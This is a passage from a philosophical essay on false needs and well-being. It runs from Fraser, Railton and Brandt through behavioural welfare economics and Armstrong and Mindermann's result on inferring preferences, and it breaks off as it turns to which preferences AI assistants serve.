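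Fraser thought some interpretations of a need were better than others. She preferred those that people reach through fair and democratic discussion, and those that don't put some groups at a disadvantage. Fairness and equality thus replace the essence claim, and they are sensible standards for public decisions. A fair discussion is also more likely to discover what helps, since the women knew things about their lives that the social workers didn't. But their agreement is then only evidence of what they need, and it can be wrong. A village might discuss goitre with perfect fairness and still conclude that its children need prayers rather than iodine, which would actually help them.

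Fraser's standard of equality also depends on some idea of people's interests. We have to know what counts as being worse off before we can say that an interpretation puts a group at a disadvantage. Fraser would hardly trust the group's own answer if it came from years of subordination.

Boss, in *Needs in Political Theory*, goes further and criticizes Nussbaum, Doyal, Gough and others for trying to ground needs in anything outside politics. Drawing on Marx, Boss argues that people create needs through repeated practices. This is a plausible account of the need for a car, since the suburb exists only because thousands of people drive out of it every morning, but not of the need for iodine, which children had long before anyone had heard of it.

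### A vote every ten years

In *Human Needs and Political Judgment*, the political theorist Lawrence Hamilton proposes institutions for arguing about needs: district assemblies, a system for giving counsel to rulers, and a vote on the constitution every ten years. He complains that liberals settle people's needs, in the form of rights, before anyone has looked at the circumstances. He agrees with Aristotle and Cicero that rulers can't judge well unless they know what citizens think, because even one-sided opinions contain part of the truth.

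But Hamilton defines needs himself instead of leaving the definition to the assemblies. He calls them "the necessary conditions and aspirations of full human functioning". Some are vital, such as water and shelter. Others are needs of agency, which include autonomy, recognition and "active and creative expression". People mostly feel these as particular social needs, for example for an efficient train service or a car. The assemblies would have plenty to discuss about these particular needs, but Hamilton puts creative expression on the list in advance, and it is very close to the activity in which Kontos and Macpherson found the human essence.

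Suppose an assembly of contented drivers votes that creative expression is a hobby and not a need. Hamilton could reply that they are mistaken, but he would then be relying on an account of full human functioning that he held before their discussion. Or he could accept the result and treat his definition as an opening proposal. This would suit his view that theorists should not settle needs beforehand, but a majority could then abolish any need by vote, including one that only a minority has.

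An assembly has a stronger case when it decides what to build. If the commuter's district votes for a railway after a fair debate, the council has the authority to tax her for it, even if she voted against it. That is a better answer to MacIntyre's question about rights than Marcuse gave. She can pay the tax and still think, perhaps correctly, that she was better off driving.

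## Judging a want by what the person would want if informed and free

It might seem up to the commuter to say whether she was better off driving. Desire theories of well-being hold that a person's good depends on what she wants. If that is right, nobody else has to bring a view of human nature to the question. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the simplest version, in which getting what we want is good for us in itself and not getting it is bad for us. Most desire theorists add that stronger desires matter more.

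False needs hardly fit into this theory, since it implies that satisfying any want benefits the person to some extent. A defender can allow that satisfying one want may frustrate others. If paying for the new car means the commuter misses three years of holidays that she wanted more, buying it was bad for her on balance. But if she is happy with the exchange, the theory gives a critic no grounds to object, and it would count what Marcuse called "euphoria in unhappiness" as ordinary euphoria.

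Few philosophers accept the simplest version, though, and their reasons have little to do with consumer society. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible, and someone else who has no wish to try pineapple but would love it. The obvious fix is to ask what these people would want if they knew more. Such a test could classify some felt needs as false and still leave the verdict to the person who has them.

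### Harsanyi, Brandt and Railton

The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences, shown in their behaviour, from their true ones. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. A man who buys a headache tonic without knowing that it is only coloured water has a manifest preference for the tonic over his money, but his true preference is to keep the money. A critic can show him this without any view of the purpose of human life, because the man himself wants his headaches to stop.

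That man is mistaken only about means. The American philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to correct people's ends as well. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described a procedure called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. A desire is rational if it survives this procedure. Brandt expected some desires to fade, including those that people absorb from others and could never have acquired by experiencing the thing itself. For example, a student may want to be a surgeon only because his parents speak of surgeons with awe. The commuter could picture the instalments, the repairs and the search for a parking space whenever she thought of the new model, and see whether she still wanted it.

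Brandt designed this procedure so that nobody tells the person what she ought to want. But a desire can also survive it because the desire is hard to change. Many people who are terrified of lifts know that lifts are safe. If someone's fear persists through every vivid reminder of this, Brandt has to count the wish to avoid lifts as rational. A desire that advertisers had planted deeply enough would pass the same test.

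Peter Railton, another American philosopher, used the informed person differently in two papers of 1986. He proposed, roughly, that X is good for A if A's informed self would want A to want X. In one of his examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and would find milk hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

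The informed self acts as an adviser because her position differs from A's. A lost walker needs a map, although a fully informed walker would have no use for one. Railton also thought that a person's good must be able to engage that person. To suppose otherwise, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Heathwood 2019, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*). MacIntyre asked what entitles a critic to judge other people's needs. Railton's account suggests an answer, which is that the critic only predicts what A's informed self would advise.

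### Marcuse's last analysis and Geuss's two tests

Marcuse also left the verdict to an improved version of the person, since he held that individuals must decide "in the last analysis", once they are free. But he meant actual people who had become free, while Railton's adviser is imaginary, so a critic can apply Railton's test today. Marcuse had reason to distrust this, because a critic who reports what the commuter would say if she were informed and free is answering for her, and may be giving his own opinion. The critic can at least compare his prediction with what people say after trying both the car and the train.

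In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Geuss asked what Marcuse and his Frankfurt colleagues could mean by real interests. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Ideal Speech*, he described their theories as "enabling those agents to determine what their true interests are". Gilabert's *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique* (forthcoming in *Ergo*) sets out two tests from Geuss's book. Under the perfect-knowledge test, your real interests are those you would form if you knew all the facts about your situation and knew what would satisfy you. Under the optimal-conditions test, they are those you would form if you were free, had correct information, and faced no deprivation or coercion.

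One objection to these tests is that people with perfect knowledge might form monstrous interests. Geuss thought this objection too moralistic. He is right if the tests are meant to find what serves a person, because cruelty could serve someone and still be wrong.

The two tests also seem to depend on each other. People who are frightened or exhausted have trouble learning what would satisfy them, and without knowing that, they have trouble creating better conditions. *A Theory of True Interests in the Work of Amartya Sen* (1999) credits Geuss with noticing this, and concludes that a person who needed both perfect knowledge and optimal conditions could never find out her true interests. But knowledge and conditions both come in degrees, and Gilabert points out that people in middling conditions can often see how to improve them. A commuter who takes two weeks' holiday may realise how tired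 she was, ask for shorter hours, and then have the energy to find out about trains.

The word "deprivation" is more troublesome, because we can't tell whether someone is deprived until we know what she needs. This matters little for food and sleep. But if living without a railway is a deprivation, the commuter is not yet in optimal conditions, and her present love of driving proves nothing. If it isn't a deprivation, we may accept her answer. Geuss defines needs by "the successful functioning of an individual or social organism" (quoted in Ogden, *On Needs and Interests*, 2006). This doesn't settle the matter, because although doctors can tell when a kidney is functioning successfully, the commuter's critics disagree about whether she is.

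### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls, too, defined a person's good by informed choice. In *A Theory of Justice*, a person's good is to carry out the plan of life they would choose after careful deliberation, with full knowledge of the facts. Rawls imagined an intelligent man who earns his living solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls accepted that counting grass would be this man's good if he still wanted only that after considering the alternatives.

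Many readers have found it hard to believe that counting blades of grass could be good for the man Rawls describes. He knows about friendship and music, and nobody is forcing him to count, yet he seems to be missing something. To explain what, an objector needs a view of a good human life, which the definition was meant to avoid. Rawls himself said we would wonder whether the man was neurotic and had acquired an aversion to human company early in life. But if neurosis would discredit his choice, the test requires a healthy mind as well as an informed one, and its defenders must define health without simply listing the things a person ought to want.

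Rawls expected such people to be rare because of the Aristotelian Principle, which holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities grow and the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts, for example, will usually prefer chess. The principle resembles Macpherson's view of human beings as developers of their capacities, but Rawls meant it as an empirical claim about motivation. If it is false of the grass counter, then his good is just unusual, whereas Macpherson would have to say that the man had failed to realise his essence. Rawls's claim is easier to defend, but it gives a social critic weaker grounds for criticism, since contented people who neglect their abilities might simply be further exceptions.

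Donald Bruckner, who also defended many adaptive preferences, argues in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being* (2016) that satisfying a desire like the grass counter's does contribute to well-being, provided the person can describe its object in a way that lets others see the attraction. The grass counter might talk about the pleasure of reaching an exact total. According to *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, it is enough that something about the object attracts him, whether or not he can describe it. This seems right, since being shy doesn't make a man's hobby worth less to him. On either view, the commuter's love of driving counts, because driving attracts her and she can explain that nobody asks her for anything during her two hours a day in the car.

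### Lives that one person can't compare

Railton's and Rawls's definitions assume that a person could be fully informed about the lives open to her. Sobel, in a 1994 paper, and the American philosopher Connie Rosati, in a 1995 paper, doubted this. To compare two lives properly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, because a written description of grief or parenthood leaves too much out. But some experiences make others impossible. Sobel's example, which he recalls in the 2009 paper, is a first kiss. Someone who has experienced a few possible first kisses can't learn what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone. Likewise, an adviser who remembers a dozen other lives can't experience life in a closed religious community as its members do if they have never seriously imagined another way to live.

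Sobel considered letting the adviser forget each life before she tries the next, then restoring all her memories at the end. She would still have to judge the lives with some particular character. Rosati stressed that what people can appreciate about a life depends on their personality, so a patient woman and a restless one would learn different things from a year in a convent. Probably no one person could appreciate every life open to her, and an adviser with no character of her own would have no basis for choosing.

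Even an adviser who managed all this might be too unlike A, the person she advises. Sobel worried that someone with such vast experience could see an ordinary life as we might see life after a severe brain injury, and decide that A would be better off dead. Railton's formula would then imply that death is good for many healthy people. We could require the adviser to care about A for A's own sake, but someone who cares about A wants what is good for A, which is what the formula was supposed to explain.

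These objections are weaker against small comparisons. Many people have commuted by both car and train, and the commuter could learn a lot from a month of each. Sobel himself still thinks informed-desire theories are the most plausible accounts of well-being available. But Marcuse wanted to know which needs people would keep in a transformed society, and nobody has lived in one.

### Why correct a desire at all?

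The Israeli philosopher David Enoch raised a different objection in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel summarises. Changing a watch's weak battery makes sense because the watch can be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery could not make it wrong. Similarly, if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be no separate fact about her good for corrected desires to match. Enoch suspected that philosophers who appeal to corrected desires either believe in an independent good or are adjusting their theory to give the answers they already accept. He made an exception for those who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many desire theorists do this.

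Sobel also gives a more direct defence of correcting desires. He compares it to an ice-cream tasting where the organisers cleanse people's palates between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They want each person to find out what the flavours are like, and they don't need an opinion about which one anyone ought to like. In the same way, information shows a person what an option would really be like as part of her life. Without it, she wants the option as she falsely imagines it. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, for instance, imagines a marriage she could never have with him.

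Enoch argued that if desire theorists want a person's good to be connected with her, they should stick to her actual desires. Sobel found this unconvincing, since travellers happily ask local people where to eat and don't feel alienated from a good restaurant they hadn't already wanted to visit. Enoch answered him in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel seems to have the better of this argument, but his defence justifies less than a critic of false needs requires. It supports giving a person a more accurate impression of her options, but not requiring her to be rested, secure or out of reach of advertisers unless that helps her see those options accurately. A driver might know exactly what driving is like and still love it because of the advertisements he grew up with. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be in such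 a theory. Informing people and freeing them look like two such roles, and Marcuse's requirement that people be free needs its own justification.

### Goods that don't depend on desire

One way to answer Enoch is to accept, as Gilabert does, that corrected desires track an independent good. Gilabert finds it more plausible that we should want things because they are good than that things are good because we want them. He observes that people who come to want something new sometimes explain the change by saying it would have been better for them even before they wanted it. Railton could say this too, since the informed self might have recommended it from the start, so the observation mainly counts against the simplest desire theory. Gilabert's point against Geuss is stronger. The interests people would form in good conditions may be evidence of their real interests, but that doesn't explain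 what makes those interests real.

Gilabert's main example is work under capitalism. He lists ten common stories that help workers accept being bossed about and doing dull, repetitive jobs. One is that workers and employers bargain as equals. This is a factual mistake, and an informed worker would no longer believe it. Another is the ideal that personal worth depends on winning in competition. Someone could know every fact about the economy and still hold that ideal, so the informed-desire test might not rule it out. Gilabert can say that the ideal is a wrong account of what is good for people. *Moral Sense and Objective Interests*, a dissertation, similarly argues that only an objective theory of interests can deal with the most insidious form of false consciousness.

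Gilabert ties a person's well-being to the valuable features of that particular person, rather than basing these objective goods on human nature. He notes that for almost any feature that supposedly defines human beings, somebody lacks it, and that some widespread features are harmful. His approach avoids a claim about the essence of the species, but he still has to say which features are valuable. A contented driver may ask why her talent for drawing, which she has never missed using, should matter more than her enjoyment of the road.

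### Wanting without being attracted

Heathwood instead counts people's actual desires, however ill-informed, but only those that involve genuine attraction. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, while in another they want only what appeals to them. Someone who gives up a sunny afternoon to visit a gloomy acquaintance wants to go in the first sense, but may not want to in the second.

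Heathwood applies this distinction to a case from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Someone injects you with an addictive drug and promises you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you have an intense desire for another dose, which you can satisfy at once. The dose is neither pleasant nor painful. If well-being were just the sum of satisfied desires, you would be better off as an addict. Heathwood's theory implies that you are not better off, as long as the dose has no appeal for you and you are merely driven to take it.

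The distinction also helps explain the timing of benefits. A smoker who is giving up may prefer all month not to smoke, and succeed every day. He does what he most wants, in the first sense of wanting, but the month can still be miserable because he is attracted to cigarettes throughout.

Heathwood's theory therefore allows for some false needs. A student who opens TikTok forty times a day may feel that she needs to, although nothing on it appeals to her any more. But Marcuse's contented drivers are attracted to their cars. Heathwood doesn't require desires to be autonomous, so an attraction that came from an advertisement counts as much as any other. His theory works best on compulsions, which people often recognise and complain about on their own.

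### Informing the commuter twice

Suppose the railway has opened and the commuter still feels she needs her car. A critic who accepts Railton's formula has to decide what "informed and free" means before judging whether this need is false.

He might begin by correcting the commuter's mistakes without changing her character. The adviser he imagines is this informed version of her, who knows the fares, the accident rates and how the advertisers chose their pictures. She has also spent a month on the trains, with no threat to her job, and found the carriages crowded and hated listening to other people's phone calls. She would want the actual commuter to keep driving, but in an old car, because the badge is the only thing about the new model she cares about.

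The critic might think that a month can't undo twenty years of driving. He then imagines an adviser who has the same information but has also spent a year without advertising, working shorter hours and living in a flat beside the station. By the end of the year the crowds no longer bother her, and she reads novels on the way to work. She remembers driving as something she enjoyed when she was too tired for anything else. She would want the actual commuter to sell the car.

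Both advisers know the same facts about cars and trains, and neither is under threat. The adviser who would keep the car knows that a year by the station would change her mind, and the one who would sell it remembers how pleasant it was to be alone on the road. Yet by Railton's formula, wanting the car is good for the commuter on the first specification and not on the second.

The critic may prefer the second adviser because rested people think more clearly. He could find evidence for this in questions that have right answers, since tired people might, for example, make more mistakes adding up instalments. But that wouldn't show that wanting to be alone is a mistake. If he objects that the first adviser learned to love driving by living in the suburb, she can reply that the second learned to love trains by living in the flat. Sobel's tasting doesn't help either, because riding the train feels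 different to each adviser, and each has an accurate impression of what it is like for her.

To choose between them, the critic has to say which woman is in better condition, which requires a view of what a well-functioning person is like. If he sees human beings as developers of their capacities, he will think the year by the station let her recover. If he sees them as consumers without limit, he may think she has lost her appetite for life. An ascetic would trust her opinion only after she had spent ten years without possessions. The critic's choice of adviser, and therefore his verdict on the car, depends on a claim about human nature, so that claim is one of his premises.

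Marcuse wrote that the degree of human freedom depends less on the range of options than on "what can be chosen and what is chosen by the individual". If that means we have to judge what people choose before we know whether they are free, we can't use their free choices to discover what is good for them.

A more cautious critic could call a need false only if the person would reject it on every plausible specification. Neither of the commuter's advisers wants her to have the new model, so her need for it is false. Lonnie's craving for milk and the headache sufferer's wish for the tonic fail the same test. These verdicts rest on facts about cars, digestion and coloured water, and on a model of the chooser that predicts how people's desires would respond to those facts, but they don't require an essence claim. The two advisers disagree about whether the commuter needs a car at all, so that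 need stays undecided. The critic still has to decide which specifications are plausible, and every one he leaves out makes it easier to condemn a need. If he dismisses the first adviser because twenty years of driving have spoiled her judgement, the commuter's need for the old car counts as false too.

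## Inferring what people really prefer from what they choose

Nobody can question an imaginary adviser, so an economist might prefer to start from choices that people have actually made. But these can conflict too. Suppose a diner in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake comes first on the counter and fruit when the fruit does, and would pay a little extra for whichever comes first. Economists traditionally infer that a person prefers what he chose to what he could have had instead, which would mean that this diner prefers cake to fruit and also fruit to cake.

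*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses this diner, adapted from a book by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, and an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students received a mug and named the prices at which they would sell it back, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. Being told that a mug is already yours seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much. At least one of the valuations seems mistaken, but it is hard to tell which.

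Behavioural economists often try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned well, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Thaler and Sunstein ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. These idealised preferences are much like Harsanyi's, but economists hope to infer them from data.

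Some choices are easy to identify as mistakes. In some energy markets, rival suppliers sell the same gas at different prices, and many customers don't pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that we can reasonably call this a mistake, because the customers surely want to pay less. But we have no equally clear measure for ranking cake against fruit. A doctor could rank them by their effect on health, but Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and the diner may care more about taste.

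### Never choosing one when the other is there

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid guessing what lies behind people's choices. They separate the things a person chooses between, such as cake and fruit, from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the setting that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare, such as the order of the food on the counter. They then propose a criterion:

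> X is better than Y for a person if, in the choice situations we admit as evidence, the person never chooses Y when X is available.

This relation can't form a cycle. Suppose that by this criterion cake was better than fruit for the diner, fruit better than yoghurt, and yoghurt better than cake. If the cafeteria offered all three, he could not choose any of them, since a better option would always be available. But he has to choose something, so the three rankings can't all hold.

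The criterion is also consistent with every choice that we have admitted as evidence. If a person picks Y from a set of options in even one of those choices, the criterion ranks nothing else in that set above Y. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked.

The criterion doesn't rank cake and fruit for the diner, though, because he sometimes chooses each when the other is available. An economist could get a ranking by throwing out some of his choices, but the result would depend on which ones. Cake comes out as better for him if the economist throws out the days when fruit stood first, and fruit does if the economist throws out the other days.

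### What could justify throwing a choice out

Bernheim and Rangel would disregard a choice when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone picks one thing when she hears the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we should trust the first choice. Another of their examples is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. These visitors plainly didn't notice the traffic, so we don't infer that they want cars to hit them.

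The diner might similarly have overlooked the fruit when it was at the back, in which case he wasn't choosing between fruit and cake. But if he overlooks whatever is at the back, we have to discard the days when cake was in front as well as the days when fruit was, which leaves no evidence of what he prefers. We could give him a printed menu instead, but the order of its items could also affect his choice.

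If the diner saw both foods and still took the one in front, we need another reason to treat one of his choices as his real preference. One suggestion is to follow his usual choice and ignore the exceptions. But if the manager puts cake in front on 300 days a year, cake will be the diner's usual choice because of where the manager put it. Bernheim and Rangel add that a person may decide best in a situation that is rare.

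Asking the diner which of his choices should count would not settle the question, because his answer would be another choice, made in its own setting, and we would need a reason to rank it above the others. If we asked him to decide that ranking too, the same problem would arise again.

Preferences are even harder to infer from choices made at different times. Someone might plan to eat fruit next Tuesday but take cake when the day comes. Some economists would trust the plan because she made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later choice because she can fully appreciate the cake only when it is in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that her choices can't settle which to trust, and they are willing to leave the question open. Anyone who insists on an answer may rely on a view of what people are for. An ascetic would probably trust the plan, while someone who sees human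 beings as consumers with unlimited desires might trust the later choice.

We can throw out the choice of the person in the dark room without any such view, using only an empirical claim about eyesight and the value judgment that a choice should count for less if the person didn't know what she was choosing.

Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with the person's choices in sound ones. This would also serve as a modest definition of a false need. Suppose the commuter misreads the instalments and signs for the new model of car late one evening in the showroom, but picks an old car whenever she compares the prices at home. Her own choices show that the new model was a mistake. But if she would also choose it at home after comparing the prices, the criterion gives a critic no reason to object, even if advertisers shaped everything she likes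 about it. It also can't rank a city of trains above a city of cars if nobody has ever let her choose between them.

### A rational agent inside the diner

Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection to preference purification. They argue that it pictures a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but faults in the person's attention, memory or willpower keep it from acting on them. The economist's task is to work out what the inner agent prefers. But nobody has explained how this agent thinks, or why its preferences should be any more consistent than the diner's.

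They imagine a man called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. Otherwise he is like the diner. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not settle which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever food is at the front. We could then remove every flaw in the diner's reasoning without changing what he does.

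In a second example, the statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Together these preferences violated his own theory of rational choice. After redescribing the gambles as a lottery with a hundred tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Someone else might have reversed the first preference instead.

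Both examples show that we can't assume a person has a consistent preference beneath inconsistent choices, but they don't rule one out. The visitor who steps in front of a car surely preferred not to be hit, and we can say so without assuming there is a perfectly rational agent inside her.

Bernheim and Rangel can reply that they never looked for hidden preferences. In their view, choices themselves should guide a planner, not anything deeper that they might reveal. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* likewise says an advantage of their approach is that it avoids assumptions about people's underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify. Infante and colleagues answer that Bernheim and Rangel still purify the data when they remove choices made with impaired reasoning. This is true, but the remaining choices can still conflict, and Bernheim and Rangel accept those conflicts. A method that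 assumed a fully rational inner agent would have no reason to accept them.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* tries to rescue the wider programme by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An economist could then look for consistent preferences that fit the diner's attitudes without supposing that an inner agent already holds them. But more than one consistent set may fit, since "always prefer cake" and "always prefer fruit" each match half of his choices.

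Hausman also replied, and in *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. They suggest that economists who want to keep the usual methods tidy people's choices into a consistent model without claiming to have discovered anything. Similarly, a researcher mapping unemployment may have to give a person with two homes a single address, but wouldn't say that she was wrong about where she really lived. This approach is honest, but it won't help a critic of false needs, who wants to know what actually serves the diner.

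Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy preferences. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that his alternative has its own limitations.

### Three diners who take the same cake

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that no amount of observation would settle these disputes. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer program observes what people do and infers what they are trying to achieve.

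They divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants to do it. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and it contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. The resulting behaviour is the policy, written π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

> π = p(R)

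Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the person's whole policy and so can predict everything the person will do. The observer still has to work out p and R.

On a day when cake stands first and the diner takes it, at least three pairs of p and R fit what he does:

| Diner | Value of cake | Value of fruit | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, wants cake | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest value |
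| Perverse, wants to avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest value |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake regardless of value |

All three diners leave with cake. The same three explanations also fit his behaviour as a whole, since a reward can depend on the situation. The rational diner wants whatever is in front, the perverse one wants to avoid it, and the third takes it without wanting anything.

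The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is one line long, because we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy anyway. The real diner may be close to such a planner. If he takes whatever is in front of him, he would behave the same way whether he loved cake or hated it.

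This matters to anyone who has to choose on his behalf. Suppose a friend orders for him without knowing how p and R are related. If she orders cake, he may value cake at −1 and fruit at 1, which is the largest error possible. Tossing a coin would halve her expected loss in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that no strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss than that.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

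The perverse diner could survive, absurd as it sounds, because natural selection works on what animals do. An animal that hated food and always did the opposite of what it wanted would eat as well as any other.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. Any pair that fits the diner must reproduce his behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The three odd pairs add only a few lines to that program, such as "ignore the reward and do this" or "reward doing this, then pick the highest reward", so they are about as simple as any pair that fits could be.

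A sensible account of the diner needs more detail than that, because it has to specify how far each choice followed his tastes and how far something led him astray. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To separate people's tastes from this bias, we would have to say how large it was for each product and perhaps for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details go beyond anything in the behaviour itself, so the sensible pair should be more complex than the odd ones. They offer this as a conjecture.

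They do prove that every pair has an opposite of about the same complexity. Given any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. So even if the sensible account of the diner were the simplest, an account in which he wanted the reverse of everything would be almost as simple. Both results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language that describes any given theory in one symbol.

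### Two sensible economists and 40 pence

The problem arises with sensible planners as well as perverse ones. Suppose the diner would pay up to 30p extra for cake when cake is in front, and up to 10p extra for fruit when fruit is in front. One economist assumes that being in front adds the same bonus, b, to either food. If cake is really worth v more to him than fruit, then v + b = 30 and b − v = 10. So b = 20 and v = 10, which means he prefers cake by 10p.

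Another economist, who has seen exactly the same choices, thinks that fruit looks much the same anywhere, while cake is tempting only when it is close, so only cake gets a bonus. Then v + b = 30 and −v = 10, which gives b = 40 and v = −10, so the chooser really prefers fruit by 10p.

They could test their equations by putting both foods at the back of the counter. If the diner then paid 10p extra for fruit, the first economist's equations would be wrong. But she could accept this result and still hold that he prefers cake. She would say that he misjudges cake at the back, where it looks duller than it really is, while the second economist thinks his judgement goes wrong at the front. They would then agree about what the diner does wherever the food is placed, and disagree only about which of his choices are errors.

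Further research has made clearer how much inferring preferences from behaviour depends on what we assume about how people choose. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch studied people who are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose better options but make mistakes in a known pattern. They proved that an observer who sees such people act on the same rewards in sufficiently different environments can recover those rewards, apart from a constant added to all of them. More data therefore helps a great deal once we know how the people we observe make choices.

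In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. In tests with simulated choosers, this sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the planners their program could learn were so inexact that they lost more accuracy than they gained by learning the biases. In 2024, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that even a slightly wrong model of how people choose can lead to very large errors about what they want. These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, since in each case the researchers either assumed something about the planner or found that not knowing it led to errors.

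### What we have to assume about choosers

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, we might assume that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want, or that someone who says "I didn't see the fruit" is usually reporting an error and not a change of taste.

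This agreement has limits. In one psychology study, people given a version of Savage's puzzle disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Another study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A critic who calls a stranger's choice a mistake may be relying on assumptions that the stranger doesn't share.

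Knowing how a person reached a choice might help us infer what they prefer, but interpreting what happens in their brain requires assumptions of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. She may want to win and judge from the cards that she will, or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and judge from his confident manner that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculation would be different, and if we could read it, we could tell which outcome she wanted. To do so, we would first have to know which events in her brain stood for cards, money and Bob.

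The theorem shows that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the errors they make in pursuing it. Separating them takes a model of the chooser, and part of that model has to be assumed in advance, because no further observation of behaviour could correct it. This makes it harder to defend the idea that a critic may use such models as long as they stay open to correction. People can still criticise the models in other ways, for instance by showing that a model which explains the diner's behaviour would also imply that the visitor wanted to be hit by a car.

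But the theorem doesn't show that the critic needs a claim about human essence. Macpherson's infinite consumer, his developer of human capacities and an ascetic could all accept that people seldom do the opposite of what they want. They would all reject the perverse diner and agree that the commuter who misread her instalments had made a mistake.

Suppose a critic could predict everything a woman who drives to work would ever do, and knew that she would keep driving even in a city with good trains. He could call this a preference for driving or a habit that overrides her preference for trains, and her behaviour would fit either description. He might choose the second because he thinks people are meant for better things than sitting in traffic, which is a claim about human essence. He could also choose it because she complains about the drive every evening and he assumes that people usually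 mean their complaints.

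## Which preferences an AI system should serve

A critic can leave open whether the commuter prefers driving or is only in the habit of it, but the developers of an AI assistant that plans her journeys have to decide what it should base its recommendations on. Researchers treat this as part of alignment, the problem of how to make AI systems act on the goals or values that people want them to have. A mistaken view of what serves people can do more damage in an AI system than in an essay, because one company may apply it to millions of people at once.

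The developers must decide whose preferences count. Suppose the commuter asks for the quickest route, and the assistant sends her down a residential street together with four hundred other drivers. The drivers all get what they asked for, but the residents have to put up with the traffic. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that researchers have tended to align systems with a single operator, who in this case would be the commuter. The developers must also decide whether to serve what she wants now, what she would want after thinking about it, or what she will come to want later.

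An AI system has to decide which of a person's preferences to serve and how to balance that person's interests against other people's, and answering one question doesn't settle the other. A system could balance drivers against residents fairly and still serve the passing whims of both. Knowing what is good for a commuter won't determine that balance either, because it is a matter of justice. Most of the dispute about false needs concerns which of the commuter's own preferences to serve.

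### Gabriel's six goals

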